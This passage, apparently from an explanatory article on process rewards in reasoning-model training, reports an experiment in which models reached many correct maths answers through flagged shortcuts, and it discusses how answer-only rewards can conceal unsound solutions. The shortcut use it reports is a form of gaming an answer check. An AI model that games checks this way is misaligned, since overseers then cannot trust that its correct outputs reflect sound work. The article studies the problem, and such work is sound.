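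The team also instructed models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the strictest instruction cut the share of correct answers from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers without a flagged shortcut fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. More than half of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers that used shortcuts, and the rest from problems that the models could solve properly.

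The same thing can happen when training rewards are compared. If a new reward turns ten unsound but correct solutions into sound ones, answer accuracy doesn't change and the process signal looks useless. If another reward adds ten lucky guesses, accuracy rises and the reward looks successful. Ren and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show which rewards cause shortcuts. A training comparison would need people or independent judges to check a sample of correct solutions from each version, as Uesato's team did in 2022.

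### What frontier developers disclose

DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their rewards, but DeepSeek gives no measurements from its experiments with process reward models, and Moonshot doesn't report what each of its process rewards contributed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less about their training methods. Their figures on exposed reasoning traces describe accidents, and don't show which process signals the companies use on purpose, how heavily they weight them, or how the models would have performed without those signals.

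Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on experiments with models of 1 to 10 billion parameters. Even within that range, VeriGate and PROGRS beat answer-only training by a smaller average margin at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion.
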